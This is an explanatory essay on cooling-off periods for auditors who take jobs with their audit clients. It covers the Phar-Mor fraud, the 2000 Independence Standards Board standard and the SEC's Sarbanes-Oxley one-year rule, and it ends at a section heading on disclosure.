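# Cooling-off rules for auditors who join their clients, and the effect of audit firm alumni on audits

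## Why an auditor's next job matters

A cooling-off period is a required wait between working on a company's audit and taking certain posts at that company. The United States has had such a rule since 2002, and the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia have similar ones. These rules respond to the revolving door, the movement of staff between an organisation and those it checks. The same issue has since come up for people who test AI models and then join the companies that build them.

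A company's managers draw up its financial statements, which show what it earned, what it owns and what it owes. In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm examines those statements and publishes an opinion on whether they give a fair picture. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion because they cannot inspect the books themselves. The federal judge Ziegler (1996) pointed out in *Edward J. DeBartolo Corp. v. Coopers & Lybrand* that an audit of one year's statements gives no assurance about the next year's.

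The company being audited pays for the audit, so an auditor who offends a client puts the audit firm's income at risk. Auditors also cannot check every transaction, so they test samples and depend on what the client's staff tell them for the rest. They therefore need what the profession calls scepticism, which means wanting evidence for an explanation even when the person giving it is pleasant.

The person who deals with the auditors on a company's behalf is very often a former auditor. Geiger, North and O'Connell (2002), in *The Auditor to Client Revolving Door and Earnings Management*, observe that an auditor who has spent several years on one client knows its systems and its people, and has also seen how other companies do things. Companies often mention this experience when they announce the hire. The trade publication CFO gave the example of Jon Gacek, an auditor at PricewaterhouseCoopers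 who in 1997 became finance chief of one of his clients, a software vendor. For less senior jobs, the reasons can be more mundane. Daoust and Malsch, in *When the client is a former auditor*, interviewed 36 former auditors who now deal with auditors from the client's side. One of them worked for a boss who cared about manufacturing costs, hated financial accounting and wanted somebody else to talk to the auditors.

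### Three ways the hire can weaken the audit

In 2000 the Independence Standards Board, an American body that wrote independence rules for auditors, identified three threats that arise when auditors take jobs with their clients, which Geiger and colleagues summarise.

One risk arises before the auditor changes jobs. An auditor who hopes to work for the client has a reason not to annoy it, and may let a doubtful figure pass. Geiger and colleagues think this worry applies most to the last year before the move, when the auditor is likely to be negotiating with the future employer. They report that the senior audit manager from PricewaterhouseCoopers at the software company MicroStrategy asked for the finance chief's job while still working on the audit, in breach of the profession's ethics rules. An auditor who hoped for a job and never got it may have been just as lenient, but would not appear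 in a list of auditors hired by clients.

Another threat comes from what the former auditor knows. An audit team plans which sites to visit, how large an item must be before anyone looks at it, and which documents to ask for. Someone who helped carry out that plan and now prepares the client's accounts can put a false figure where the team will not look. One of Daoust and Malsch's interviewees, who had moved to a company that his old firm audited, compared his position to a card game in which all the other players show their hands.

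An auditor's move to a client can also affect how the colleagues who stay at the audit firm do their work. Auditors decide how much to test partly by judging how risky a client is, and *That's What Friends Are For* (Bird, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that trust in a former colleague's honesty and ability can lead them to set that risk too low. They may also accept an explanation that they would have questioned from a stranger. Part of the reason is affection, and one former auditor told Daoust and Malsch that the annual audit was the best two weeks of the year. Rank also plays a part. Another former auditor described sending a junior auditor back to his manager over a request that seemed stupid, and the manager then phoned to apologise. A third was audited by two people he had coached at the firm, and he steered them away from work he considered a waste of time.

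### Phar-Mor

Bird and colleagues illustrate the danger of inside knowledge with Phar-Mor, a discount drugstore chain from Youngstown, Ohio, that collapsed in 1992. Drawing on an earlier account by Buckless and colleagues, they write that senior managers were able to hide a fraud because they had once worked for the company's auditor, Coopers & Lybrand, and knew what its staff looked for. The details of the case support only part of this account.

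The television documentary *How to Steal $500 Million* (Gilmore, Judge and Solman, 1994) shows how the scheme worked. Phar-Mor's president, Mickey Monus, had committed the chain to underselling Wal-Mart, and it began to lose money. According to the finance chief, Pat Finn, Monus crossed out the bad results and wrote in better ones. Staff kept the true figures in a separate "sub-ledger". Before an audit, they still had a $12 million loss to hide, so they divided it among 129 stores, about $93,000 each, and raised the stated value of each store's stock by that amount. A six-pack of Coke that sold for $1.98 might be recorded at $2.30.

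Auditors guard against this by attending while staff count the stock. Coopers, which had won the account with a very low bid, checked only four stores and told Phar-Mor months in advance which four. Phar-Mor's executives then filled those four with goods and spread the false stock across the others, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Ghost Goods* (2001). (The article gives a total of 300 stores and the documentary gives 129, perhaps because the chain was growing fast and the figures belong to different years.) The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Litigation Release No. 14716* (1995) puts the overstatement of income at $290 million over the fiscal years 1987 to 1991, with about $238 million more in 1992. A travel agent, rather than the auditors, ended the fraud when she showed her landlord, an investor in Phar-Mor, a Phar-Mor cheque that had paid the bills of Monus's basketball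 league.

Advance knowledge of the audit plan was clearly very valuable to these people, but it is much less clear that former auditors supplied it. In *Phar-Mor Inc*, Gasbarre names two Coopers accountants who had moved to the company, Jeffrey Walley and Stanley Cherelstein. The SEC alleged in its complaint that the scheme had begun by 1987 and that Walley took part from July 1990. Cherelstein joined Phar-Mor in 1990 and told the documentary makers that he learned of the fraud almost two years later, by which time auditors had already missed the inflated inventory in several audits. Coopers also told Phar-Mor which stores its auditors would visit, so the company did not need an insider to find out.

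The main dispute in court was how much any audit could have done. David McLean, a lawyer for Coopers, argued that an auditor is "a watchdog, but not a bloodhound", and that it is very hard to get around senior finance managers who set out to deceive. The jury still found against the firm. Ziegler let most of the verdict stand, holding that the evidence was enough to conclude that Coopers would have discovered the fraud if it had followed generally accepted auditing standards. The investors who sued also had an explanation that didn't involve auditors changing jobs. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in the MIT Sloan Management Review, recounts their contention that the partner in charge of the audit was hungry for business after missing a share of profits. He had begun selling services to relatives and associates of Phar-Mor's president. The case is therefore good evidence of what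 a dishonest company can do with an audit plan, but it gives only weak support to the idea that hiring former auditors made the fraud possible.

### What a waiting period can and cannot do

American law now effectively makes an auditor wait a year before taking a senior finance post at the client. There is no reason to expect that wait to work equally well against all three threats.

A cooling-off period delays the reward for an auditor who wants a job with a client. A company that needs a finance chief now will seldom hold the post open for a year, so a favour done during this year's audit is less useful to the auditor than it was before the rule. It may still help, since an ambitious auditor can build up goodwill for later. Geiger and colleagues add, following the Board, that a client determined to pay off a crooked auditor could use consulting contracts or other payments once the auditor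 has left the firm, and the hiring ban does not cover these.

A wait looks most useful against knowledge of the audit plan, because that knowledge goes out of date. A year later the team may have chosen different sites, samples and people. The wait only helps if the team does change them. If Coopers had kept announcing its four stores in advance, no wait would have been long enough. Some knowledge also stays useful for more than a year. The interviewee with the card game knew how his former boss thought about accounting questions, and people tend not to change such habits every year. An audit firm could get much of the benefit without any wait by redrawing its plan as soon as somebody leaves for the client.

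Friendship is hard for a cooling-off period to address. Two people who worked side by side for ten years will probably still like each other after a year apart, and a junior who looked up to a partner may go on doing so. As staff leave the audit firm, fewer people there will know the leaver, but this takes time. A year might at least let the leaver's own loyalties settle. One of Daoust and Malsch's interviewees, three months after leaving the firm, spent an evening working in the same room as the audit team and kept having to remember which side to be on.

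### The case for letting auditors go

The trust that worries regulators can also improve an audit. Bird and colleagues set out the argument that people who trust each other talk more freely, and that a cooperative accountant at the client can help auditors design tests that catch more errors. Former auditors may also work more carefully when they feel answerable to people from their old firm. One of Daoust and Malsch's interviewees described sending the auditors each new type of transaction, with the company's reasoning, and asking them to raise any objections before the quarter closed.

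Daoust and Malsch are warier of the same behaviour. A client who has every document numbered and ready saves the auditors time, but also steers them towards the questions that those documents answer. They call this filtering. They also found auditors relying on former colleagues in other ways. Some asked an interviewee to do analyses that were the audit team's job, and the interviewee refused. The line between helping an auditor and doing the auditor's thinking is hard to draw, and the interviewees did not all draw it in the same place.

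Restricting auditors' next jobs may also affect who becomes an auditor. Many accountants use audit work as a way into a corporate career, and Geiger and colleagues note that the prospect of a senior job at a client may draw talented people into the profession. Without that prospect, audit firms may have to recruit from a weaker field, which would make every client's audit slightly worse in order to protect the few that lose a senior auditor. Limits on hiring may also hurt small companies more than others, because they already struggle to compete with better-known companies for staff, as the Independence Standards Board pointed out in the Journal of Accountancy's *ISB Issues Employment Standard* (2000).

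### Independence, and the signs of a good audit

Auditors distinguish between independence in fact, which is actual freedom from bias, and independence in appearance, which is whether an informed outsider would believe the auditor is unbiased. Gene Godick, a finance chief and former senior audit manager, told the publication CFO that he found it hard to imagine his old staff giving way to a client, but he accepted that auditors must also appear independent.

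Actual independence and the appearance of independence can each fail without the other. An auditor who secretly hopes for a job at the client may look perfectly independent. Geiger and colleagues report that, until Waste Management had to correct its accounts, every finance chief and chief accounting officer at the company had come from its auditor, Arthur Andersen. An outsider who knew this would have had reason to doubt the audit, whether or not any particular auditor was biased. A cooling-off period may therefore improve the appearance of independence even if it changes no auditor's conduct, although that is a weaker reason for restricting people's careers.

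Researchers can't observe bias directly, so they look for signs of it in published accounts. The crudest sign is a misstatement, which is a figure that turns out to have been materially wrong. Phar-Mor's stock values, for example, were hugely misstated. This measure captures serious misreporting, but only after somebody has found it.

Abnormal accruals are meant to detect subtler problems. Accountants record a sale when the company makes it, even if the customer pays months later, so profit and cash flow differ in any given year. Accruals are that difference, and most are legitimate. Researchers use a statistical model to estimate a company's expected accruals from facts such as its sales, and they call the unexplained part abnormal or, in some papers, discretionary. A large unexplained amount may mean that managers skewed their accounting estimates to reach a profit they wanted, perhaps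 without breaking any rules, or that the model fits the company badly.

A going-concern opinion is an auditor's published doubt that a company can stay in business for the next year. Clients dread these opinions, so an auditor who doesn't issue one to a struggling company may be giving way to pressure. Large, healthy companies rarely receive one, so researchers can learn little about them from these opinions. Bird and colleagues left going-concern opinions out of their work on big American companies because they varied too little there.

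All of these measures reflect both the auditor's work and the client's. Clean accounts can come from a strict auditor or from an honest and competent finance department, and hiring an experienced auditor may well improve that department.

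## The 2000 US standard that chose safeguards over a waiting period

The Independence Standards Board considered a cooling-off period two years before Congress imposed one, and decided against it. The Board was then three years old (SEC notice, Federal Register, 2000). In July 2000 it confirmed its Standard No. 3, *Employment with Audit Clients*, which let auditors join a client without a waiting period as long as the audit firm took certain precautions.

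### Twenty years of argument

American accountants had been debating these moves since the 1970s. In 1978 the Cohen Commission, a panel set up by the profession's main body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), proposed that audit firms stop helping staff find jobs with clients. Schleifer and Shockley, in *Policies To Promote Auditor Independence*, later asked various groups about such ideas. According to Geiger and colleagues, bank loan officers agreed with the proposal, but partners in large audit firms disagreed.

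In the same year, Imhoff published the first study of how often auditors joined clients and what other people thought of it. According to Geiger and colleagues, he found that of 258 audit staff who resigned over a one-year period, 53 joined a client of their firm, and 42 of them had worked on that client's audit. Another 152 joined companies that their firm did not audit.

Imhoff also asked 110 bankers, 110 financial analysts and 110 accountants about an imaginary auditor who takes a job with a company he or she has audited. He varied the auditor's rank and the time since the audit. The accountants thought a supervisor could be independent if more than six months had passed, but the bankers and analysts had doubts for up to 18 months. If the auditor had not been a supervisor, all the groups worried only about gaps of less than six months. These answers are useful evidence about the appearance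 of independence, but they don't measure how long a former auditor's influence lasts.

Later surveys found similar doubts. Firth reported in 1981 that bankers' lending decisions were significantly less favourable when a company's finance director had previously run its audit for ten years. In 1993 Koh and Mahathevan questioned 45 middle managers on an MBA course. According to Warrick and Booker's summary in *Audit firm independence safeguards for the revolving door practice*, they had more doubts about a gap of six months than one of thirty, and more when a former audit supervisor took a financial reporting job.

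A 1991 AICPA ethics ruling required an auditor with a possible job at a client to leave the audit until the offer was settled, and required the firm to consider whether the auditor's earlier work needed further checks. The auditor could still take the job. In June 1993 the AICPA's board asked the SEC to bar public companies from hiring the partner in charge of their audit for one year after that partner last worked on it.

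In reply, the SEC's accounting staff accepted in the *Staff Report on Auditor Independence* (1994) that significant frauds had come to light at companies which had hired former audit partners into senior finance posts. But they thought it would be difficult, "if not impossible", for the SEC to forbid a company to hire the person it considered best for the job. They also argued that investors are in most danger while a compliant partner still controls the audit. When that partner leaves, a successor looks at the company afresh, so a partner helping to hide a fraud may prefer to stay.

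That argument is more persuasive for conspirators than for an auditor who goes easy on a possible employer, who has no secret to guard and good reason to leave when the offer comes.

In a footnote, the staff described a way around their own legal objection. The SEC could leave companies free to hire whom they liked, but treat a hired partner's old firm as no longer independent for a number of years. The staff thought the major firms might then make new partners promise not to take such jobs. Although the profession had asked the SEC to act, the staff did not recommend this approach and suggested that the AICPA consider its own ethics rule. In 1998 the SEC's chair, Arthur Levitt, was still urging accountants to write more guidelines on the subject.

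### How the safeguards were meant to work

The SEC later quoted the central principle of Standard No. 3 in its *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* (2000). Under this principle, an audit firm loses its independence if a client employs one of the firm's former professionals whose knowledge or relationships could harm the audit, "unless the firm has taken steps that effectively eliminate such risk." The test is demanding, but the audit firm itself was to judge whether it had met it.

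Suppose a retailer wants to hire a manager from its audit team as controller, the person who runs its accounts. Under the standard, as Geiger and colleagues describe it, she must promptly tell her firm about the talks. The firm must immediately take her off the audit, then review her work to judge whether she was sceptical enough. These steps address the risk that she has been lenient in the hope of a job. Removing her prevents further favours, and the review may catch earlier ones. It will not catch them all, because the audit file may not show which questions she chose not to pursue.

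If she accepts the job, the standard requires the remaining audit team to consider whether to change its plan, because she knows the old one. This requirement is fairly weak, since the team could decide to change nothing.

The firm must also make sure that the people on the audit have the standing and objectivity to deal with her. This safeguard is meant to counter friendship and deference, and a court case from the same year suggests why it might be needed. The SEC (2000) cited *AUSA Life Insurance v. Ernst & Young*, in which an appeals court repeated a trial judge's criticism of the "seeming spinelessness" of the partner in charge of an audit. The judge partly blamed the partner's close relationship with the company's chief executive, a former partner in the same firm.

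A more ordinary acquaintance may also matter. In an experiment that Parlin and Bartlett published in 1994, auditors decided how large an error had to be to matter to an audit. They set a higher threshold, which generally means less testing, when the client's controller had managed the previous year's audit. The company was imaginary, but the experiment provides evidence about auditors' own judgements, whereas the surveys had measured only what people thought of auditors.

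The standard had a further check for people who joined a client within a year of leaving the audit firm. If the retailer's new controller had significant dealings with the audit team, an auditor from elsewhere in the firm had to review the next annual audit, but no later ones, for signs that the team had trusted her too readily. The Board treated the first year as especially risky, but it required more checking and still allowed the hire.

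The remaining safeguard concerned the capital that partners invest in their firm and any retirement payments it owes them. Geiger and colleagues report that the leaver had to settle these balances within five years, and that the client had to tell its shareholders about the person's old job. Outstanding balances create a problem beyond the three threats the Board had identified. The SEC explained that if a former auditor depends on the firm for retirement pay, either may be able to influence the other.

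### Relying on auditors to own up

Every step the firm was supposed to take before the move depended on the auditor telling it about the job talks. The 1991 ruling had not deterred the job-seeking audit manager at MicroStrategy. If an auditor keeps quiet, the firm may have to rely on a colleague to report the talks.

Kaplan and Whitecotton (2001), in *An examination of auditors' reporting intentions when another auditor is offered client employment*, tested whether audit seniors, who work under managers, would report a hypothetical manager who had broken the ruling. According to Geiger and colleagues, the seniors were generally unlikely to do so. They were more willing if they thought reporting would do them little personal harm, or if they felt it was their responsibility.

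The experiment measured intentions, and the true reporting rate could be even lower, because reporting one's own boss is probably harder in a real office, where the boss may also write one's appraisal. An audit firm could encourage reporting by offering a confidential way to do it and making clear whose duty it is. Both steps would address the factors that Kaplan and Whitecotton found to matter.

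If secret talks with a client lead to a job, the firm at least learns of them when the auditor resigns and can then review the auditor's past work. But by then the auditor may have completed another audit of that client.

### The Board's reasons for rejecting a wait

The Board thought that a mandatory wait would be difficult to enforce. The SEC staff's 1994 footnote is a strong reply, because an audit firm that stands to lose a client has good reason to enforce the wait itself. It is also fairly easy to find out who has become a listed company's finance chief, and much harder to find out whether an auditor has privately discussed a job with a client. The safeguards that apply before the move therefore look harder to enforce than the wait that the Board rejected.

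It was also hard to decide which auditors a waiting period should cover, and the Board was right that any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. The AICPA's 1993 proposal covered only the partner in charge, so it would have missed a manager who knew the audit plan just as well. But the surveys gave a reasonable guide, since respondents were most worried about supervisors who went on to prepare the client's accounts and much less worried about junior staff.

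Within months, the SEC also showed that a regulator could specify the relevant posts at the client. Its *Revision* defined a "financial reporting oversight role" as one that can influence the financial statements or the people who prepare them. Examples included the chief executive, the controller and the vice president of marketing, whose sales policies affect the revenue a company reports.

The Board also noted that companies benefit from being able to hire from the audit team at all levels, but a rule limited to senior finance posts would not affect most of those hires. It would most hurt a company that needed a new controller immediately and had an obvious candidate on its audit team.

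The Board also worried that fewer talented people would become auditors if it closed off some of their future jobs. Imhoff's figures suggest the effect would be modest. Only about one in six of the leavers he studied had joined a client whose audit they had worked on, and far more had gone to companies where no wait would apply. However, his data were more than twenty years old by then, and they count only the people who moved, while the prospect of a senior post at a client might attract many recruits who never get one.

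The Board was concerned about small companies, but Clarence Hein, who ran a Denver audit firm with many SEC-registered clients, told the Journal of Accountancy that in his experience few people went to work for audit clients. If that was typical, a waiting period would have burdened small companies little, though it would also have prevented little harm. Small companies may also have fewer finance staff who could notice a new controller's mistakes, which is a reason for more caution about hiring one from the audit firm.

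None of these objections seems decisive against a narrow rule for senior auditors who take senior finance posts, but they are much stronger against a broad rule covering everyone who has worked on an audit. The Board had no good evidence on the harm from auditors joining their clients, and Geiger and colleagues knew of no earlier published research that had tested for it in companies' accounts.

### The SEC's half-agreement

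When the SEC revised its own rules in November 2000, it supported safeguards in principle but objected that the Board's version relied on an audit firm to assess its own self-interest. In the SEC's experience, such controls did not by themselves ensure that firms obeyed even the most basic independence rules. It preferred uniform requirements that left less to the firm's judgement.

The SEC had asked for views on a cooling-off period, and several respondents supported one, but it concluded that a wait would unnecessarily restrict former auditors' job opportunities. It instead set uniform requirements for cutting ties with the old firm. A former partner who became a client's chief accounting officer could have no influence over the audit firm's operations or finances and no capital left in it. Any retirement pay had to be a fixed amount from a fully funded plan or a similar arrangement. An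 auditor who met these conditions could start work at the client immediately, with recent knowledge of the audit plan and friends on the audit team. The SEC's rule did less to address those two threats than the Board's safeguards did.

### Do safeguards reassure outsiders?

The safeguards approach remained in use after the Board's debate with the SEC. When Warrick and Booker studied the question, American auditors of private companies still followed AICPA safeguards, while auditors of public companies were subject to a one-year waiting period. The AICPA's safeguards included ending financial ties with the departing auditor, considering changes to the audit plan and reviewing the audit afterwards.

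Warrick and Booker sent bank loan officers a case in which a private company applies for a loan after hiring its audit manager as controller. One version had the AICPA safeguards alone, another added a compulsory outside review of the audit firm's work, and a third added a one-year wait. Average confidence in the auditor's independence, on a scale from zero to ten, ranged from 6.44 with the safeguards alone to 7.48 with the wait. The difference was not statistically significant, which the researchers took as support for the view that the existing rules were as effective as stricter ones.

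The data are too thin for that, because only 46 of 1,125 loan officers sent usable replies, about 15 for each version of the case. A study that small could easily miss a real difference. Wright and Booker had earlier surveyed members of the state boards that regulate accountants and found that a wait of a year or more did improve perceptions of independence. But their survey did not specify which other safeguards the audit firm had to follow, so respondents may have been comparing a wait with nothing at all. Wilson found in *Client-To-Auditor Employment Offers and Auditor Independence in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* that 96 nonprofessional investors considered auditors more objective as the safeguards around a job offer became stronger.

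## The one-year rule in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

In November 2000 the SEC decided that auditors did not need to wait before joining a client. In July 2002, after a run of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules for public companies and their auditors and was the first American law to impose a waiting period.

### The scandals that moved Congress

Congress acted after hearings on the collapse of the energy company Enron. Geiger and colleagues name Enron, Waste Management and MicroStrategy as scandals behind the hiring provision, and they also discuss the telecoms company Global Crossing. All four companies were connected with a former or departing auditor, but in quite different ways.

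Global Crossing is the clearest case, because its vice president for finance had been the Arthur Andersen partner in charge of its audit. Some of the Waste Management finance chiefs who came from Andersen may have left it years before they took the post. The MicroStrategy case concerned an audit manager's request for a job. Geiger and colleagues list Enron among the companies that had hired a senior finance executive from their auditor, but they do not name the person.

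These details, from press reports of the time, identify who moved but do not show that any of the moves caused false accounts. Showing that would require evidence that an audit team dropped a question because a former boss told it to, or that a former auditor put a false figure where the team never looked. Geiger and colleagues describe no such evidence at the four companies.

Hires from the audit firm were also very common. A 1999 study by Behn and colleagues, cited in Daugherty and Dickins's *The Value of 'Cooling Off'* (2008), found that about 33 per cent of finance chiefs at Fortune 1,000 companies had experience with their company's current audit firm. At that rate, any list of large frauds will probably include a few companies with such hires, even if the hires are harmless. A fairer test would compare companies that hired from their auditor with similar companies that did not.

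Congress passed the Act without such a test. Geiger and colleagues sent their paper to the SEC in December 2002, when the Act was already law and the SEC was working out how to apply it. They supported the restriction but said they could not test whether it would be effective.

The hiring provision was also only one of several changes described in the SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* (2003), the release that put this part of the Act into effect. Audit firms could no longer sell many kinds of consulting to the companies they audited, the partners in charge of an audit had to hand it over after five years, and audit committees had to approve the auditor's services in advance. If audits did improve after 2002, it would be hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to the waiting period.

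### Who has to wait

Section 206 of the Act makes it unlawful for an accounting firm to audit a public company if one of the company's top officers worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit "in any capacity" during the year before the current audit began. The rule covers the chief executive, the chief financial officer, the chief accounting officer, the controller and anyone in an equivalent position.

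The SEC adopted its detailed version of the one-year rule in January 2003 as Rule 2-01(c)(2)(iii) of Regulation S-X, which governs financial statements. The rule took effect on 6 May 2003 and did not apply to anyone who had already started working for the client.

The SEC said the practical aims of the wait were to keep personal relationships and the new executive's knowledge of the audit plan from harming the audit. These are two of the three threats that the Independence Standards Board had listed. The SEC's aims did not include the third threat, that an auditor might go easy on a future employer.

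The SEC first proposed to cover everyone on the audit engagement team, however little they had done. Some accounting firms wanted the rule to cover only partners. The SEC refused because the Act's phrase "in any capacity" plainly covers more than partners, but it accepted that some team members hardly take part. Its example was a junior who spends one day watching a client count its stock and has little contact with the client's managers or the rest of the team.

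The final rule therefore covers anyone who spends more than ten hours on the company's audit during the annual audit period, including work on its quarterly reports. It also covers the lead partner and the concurring partner, who reviews the lead partner's work, however few hours they work.

The ten-hour threshold is so low that a trainee who spends two days on an audit has to wait as long as the manager who planned it, although the surveys before 2002 found much less worry about junior staff. The low threshold probably does little harm, since companies seldom make trainees their controller. It is also easy to apply, because an audit firm can usually check its time records to see who worked more than ten hours, whereas the Board's standard required the firm to judge whose knowledge and friendships might harm the audit.

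### Which jobs count

Instead of relying on the four titles in the Act, the SEC used its broader definition of a "financial reporting oversight role" from 2000. The SEC (2021) text of the rule gives these examples:

- members of the board of directors
- the chief executive, president and chief operating officer
- the chief financial officer, chief accounting officer, controller and treasurer
- the general counsel
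- the directors of internal audit and of financial reporting.

Companies and audit firms, including Eli Lilly and PricewaterhouseCoopers, asked the SEC to limit the rule to the four titles. The Consumer Federation of America backed the wider test. The SEC widened the list mainly because titles mean different things at different companies, and one company's controller may do a job that someone else does at another. It also wanted to include directors, who may deal closely with the audit team. A fixed list of four would have been easier to follow, but a company could have avoided the rule by giving its new hire a different title.

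The one-year rule does not cover ordinary accounting jobs. An auditor can leave the audit firm and immediately become a bookkeeper at the client, provided the job gives no influence over the financial statements or the people who prepare them. The SEC's older requirement to cut financial ties with the audit firm may still apply, because it also covers jobs with more than minimal influence over the accounting records. That requirement does not end after a year, so if a former partner becomes the client's chief financial officer after waiting the full year but still has capital in the audit firm, the firm is not independent.

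It was less clear how the rule applied within a group of companies. The SEC had proposed to cover jobs at the client and all its affiliates, but dropped the affiliates after audit firms objected that they could not keep track of them. Its 2003 release said that team members could take positions at a company's subsidiaries. That August its staff gave a more cautious answer, included in the SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* (2017). The rule can cover a job at a subsidiary if the person is involved in the parent's financial reporting and affects the group's combined accounts. A team member would probably have to wait before becoming finance chief of a subsidiary that earns most of the group's profit, but might not have to for a tiny one.

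### Mergers and emergencies

The rule makes an exception for some mergers. Suppose an auditor works on a large retailer's accounts, then leaves to become controller of a small retailer that the audit firm does not audit. Six months later, the large retailer buys the small one and makes the former auditor controller of the whole group. Without the exception, the audit firm would lose its independence because of a takeover that neither it nor its former employee had planned. The exception applies only if the person did not take the job with the merger in mind, and if the merged company's audit committee knows that the person used to work for the audit firm.

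The rule also has an exception for "an emergency or other unusual situation", as long as the audit committee decides that the hire is in investors' interests. The SEC expected companies to use this exception very rarely. The SEC added it partly for foreign companies, after the accounting firm Deloitte and the European Commission warned that the rule could be extremely difficult or costly to follow in some countries. The SEC had also learned that labour law in some places prevents audit firms from restricting their employees' next jobs.

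This exception is the weakest part of the rule. A committee of the hiring company decides whether it applies, and the SEC noted that its independence rules did not themselves require that committee to be independent. The rule also doesn't define an emergency, so the committee has to decide what counts. The term presumably covers the sudden death of a finance chief a week before the annual report is due, but not a shortage of good candidates.

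### Investment funds

Investment funds need a separate version of the rule because outside companies usually run them and prepare their accounts. The SEC therefore covers oversight posts anywhere in the "investment company complex", roughly the fund, its manager and their related companies, if the post relates to the fund's operations and financial reporting. Work on the audit of any registered fund in the group counts, so someone who has just audited a manager's bond fund cannot go straight to a post overseeing the accounts of its share fund unless the audit firm gives up the audit work.

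The SEC's first draft covered oversight posts throughout the group. The Investment Company Institute, which represents funds, objected that this would prevent an auditor from taking a finance job at a related business that had nothing to do with the funds. The SEC agreed and narrowed the rule. The SEC's *Qualifications of Accountants* (2020) amended the definition of an investment company complex, so the group's boundary is no longer exactly the one the SEC drew in 2003.

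### Why a year can last almost two

The Act counts back one year from the start of an audit, but audit work has no obvious first day, and different members of the team start at different times. The SEC therefore set one date for everybody. Each audit period begins the day after the company files its annual report and ends on the day it files the next one. An auditor who works on one period's audit must wait until the firm has completed another annual audit.

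The SEC gave an example of a company that files its annual reports on 15 March 2003, 5 April 2004, 10 March 2005 and 30 March 2006. The 2003 audit period runs from 16 March 2003 to 5 April 2004, and the 2004 period runs from 6 April 2004 to 10 March 2005. If somebody who works on the audit at any time in the 2003 period starts in an oversight post at the company before 11 March 2005, the audit firm loses its independence. Somebody who works on the audit in the 2004 period must wait until 31 March 2006.

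The length of the wait depends on when in the period the person stops:

| Last work on the audit | Earliest start in an oversight post | Length of wait |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March 2003 | 11 March 2005 | Almost 24 months |
| 5 April 2004 | 11 March 2005 | About 11 months |
| 6 April 2004 | 31 March 2006 | Almost 24 months |
| 10 March 2005 | 31 March 2006 | Just under 13 months |

The wait can be slightly shorter than a year if the company files its next report earlier than the last one. FindLaw's *Recent Rulemaking Activity by the Securities and Exchange Commission* gives the example of a company that files on 31 March in both years. An auditor who stops work by the end of March 2003 can join on 1 April 2004, a wait of one year. But an auditor who had stopped the previous summer would also have to wait until that day.

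One more day's work can therefore lengthen the wait by more than a year. In the SEC's example, a lead partner who stops work on the audit on 5 April 2004 can join the company in March 2005. If the partner does an hour's work on the audit on 6 April, the date moves to the end of March 2006. Other team members can do up to ten hours' work in the new period without their date moving.

The timing also gives an auditor who wants to join the client no reason to leave the audit early. The auditor can start the new job on the same date whether they leave the audit in May 2003 or stay until the report is filed the following April. But the auditor and the client are likely to settle their remaining disagreements in the last weeks of the audit, and someone who wants a job with the client is poorly placed to take part.

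The wording of the rule is a little looser than the SEC's example. The test is whether the person was on the audit team during the year before audit procedures began. Someone who stopped on 24 March 2003 was not on the team in the year before 6 April 2004, so a literal reading might allow them to join the client before March 2005. An audit firm would be unwise to rely on that reading, because the SEC's release gives this very date as an example of someone who must wait until March 2005.

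A company about to sell shares to the public for the first time may have hired a controller from its audit team while it was still private and the SEC's rule did not apply. The SEC staff said that if the company's filing includes three years of audited accounts, the auditor must meet the one-year rule for all three, so a hire that was legal at the time could cause problems years later. The SEC changed its definition of the audit and professional engagement period in 2020, which may have shortened this look-back period.

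### Who bears the penalty

The rule allows the auditor to take the job, but if the auditor takes it too soon, the audit firm is no longer independent of the company and cannot audit it. The company must therefore either delay the hire or change audit firms.

Daugherty and Dickins describe a company that hires a member of its audit team in December 2007, while that person is still working on the 2007 audit. The audit firm then cannot give an opinion on either the 2007 or the 2008 accounts. The company has to find a new auditor with the financial year almost over, and the new firm has to audit a year in which it was not the company's auditor. Few companies would accept this disruption to hire a particular controller.

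The rule is close to the approach the SEC's accounting staff sketched in 1994. It places the burden on the audit firm and the company, which can both prevent the problem. The audit firm knows who worked on the audit and stands to lose the client, and the company can postpone the former auditor's start date. The former auditor risks little, but a company is unlikely to hire them if it would then have to replace its audit firm.

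If the firm continues the audit anyway, it breaks the law. *Recent Auditor Independence Cases Suggest SEC's Operation Broken*, an article from the law firm Hunton, lists the provisions the SEC typically uses. One makes it unlawful for a public company's auditor not to be independent, and others allow the SEC to censure or suspend accountants for improper conduct. The company may also be in breach, because it has to file accounts audited by an independent firm.

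Some earlier safeguards remain alongside the waiting period. The SEC expects an audit firm with more than 500 SEC-registered clients to have written policies, much like the Board's, for auditors who discuss a job with a client. The auditor should report the talks promptly and be removed from the audit, and the firm should review the auditor's past work. These policies are among the quality controls a large firm needs to keep its independence when one of its people unknowingly breaches the rules. As under the Board's standard, they depend on the auditor reporting the talks.

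Section 303 of the Act deals with the company's side of such a bargain. It forbids directors and officers to influence an auditor fraudulently in order to make the accounts misleading. According to FindLaw, when the SEC proposed its rule under that section in October 2002, it listed an offer of future employment as one kind of inducement that might break the law. The section can therefore apply to the job offer itself, whereas a waiting period only delays the job. But a violation is much harder to prove than a start date, because ordinary job offers are legal and the SEC would have to show the purpose of this one.

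### When the client's staff join the audit firm

People also move from the company to its audit firm, and the SEC has a different rule for them. The main danger is that they will check their own work. A former controller who joins the audit team might have to decide whether her own estimates were reasonable.

Under Rule 2-01(c)(2)(iv), an audit firm can hire a client's former director, officer or employee immediately. But the firm is not independent if that person takes part in, or is in a position to influence, the audit of any period in which they worked for the client. The rule applies to former employees of every rank and has no ten-hour threshold.

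Suppose the controller leaves the client in June 2024 and joins the audit firm in July. She must stay away from the audit of the 2024 accounts because she worked for the client for half of that year, but she could work on an audit that covered only 2025. The firm can still hire her, since the restriction applies only to audits that cover a period when she worked for the client.

This deals well with the problem of checking one's own work but not with loyalty. By 2025 she may still like her old colleagues and want to defend the accounting methods she chose. The SEC can use its general test of whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgement. That test has no fixed waiting period, and the audit firm has to apply it to each case.

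Different rules are reasonable for people who move from an audit firm to a client and people who move from a client to an audit firm. An audit firm can easily assign a new employee to other clients, but a company's finance chief has to work on its accounts.

### The argument for disclosure instead

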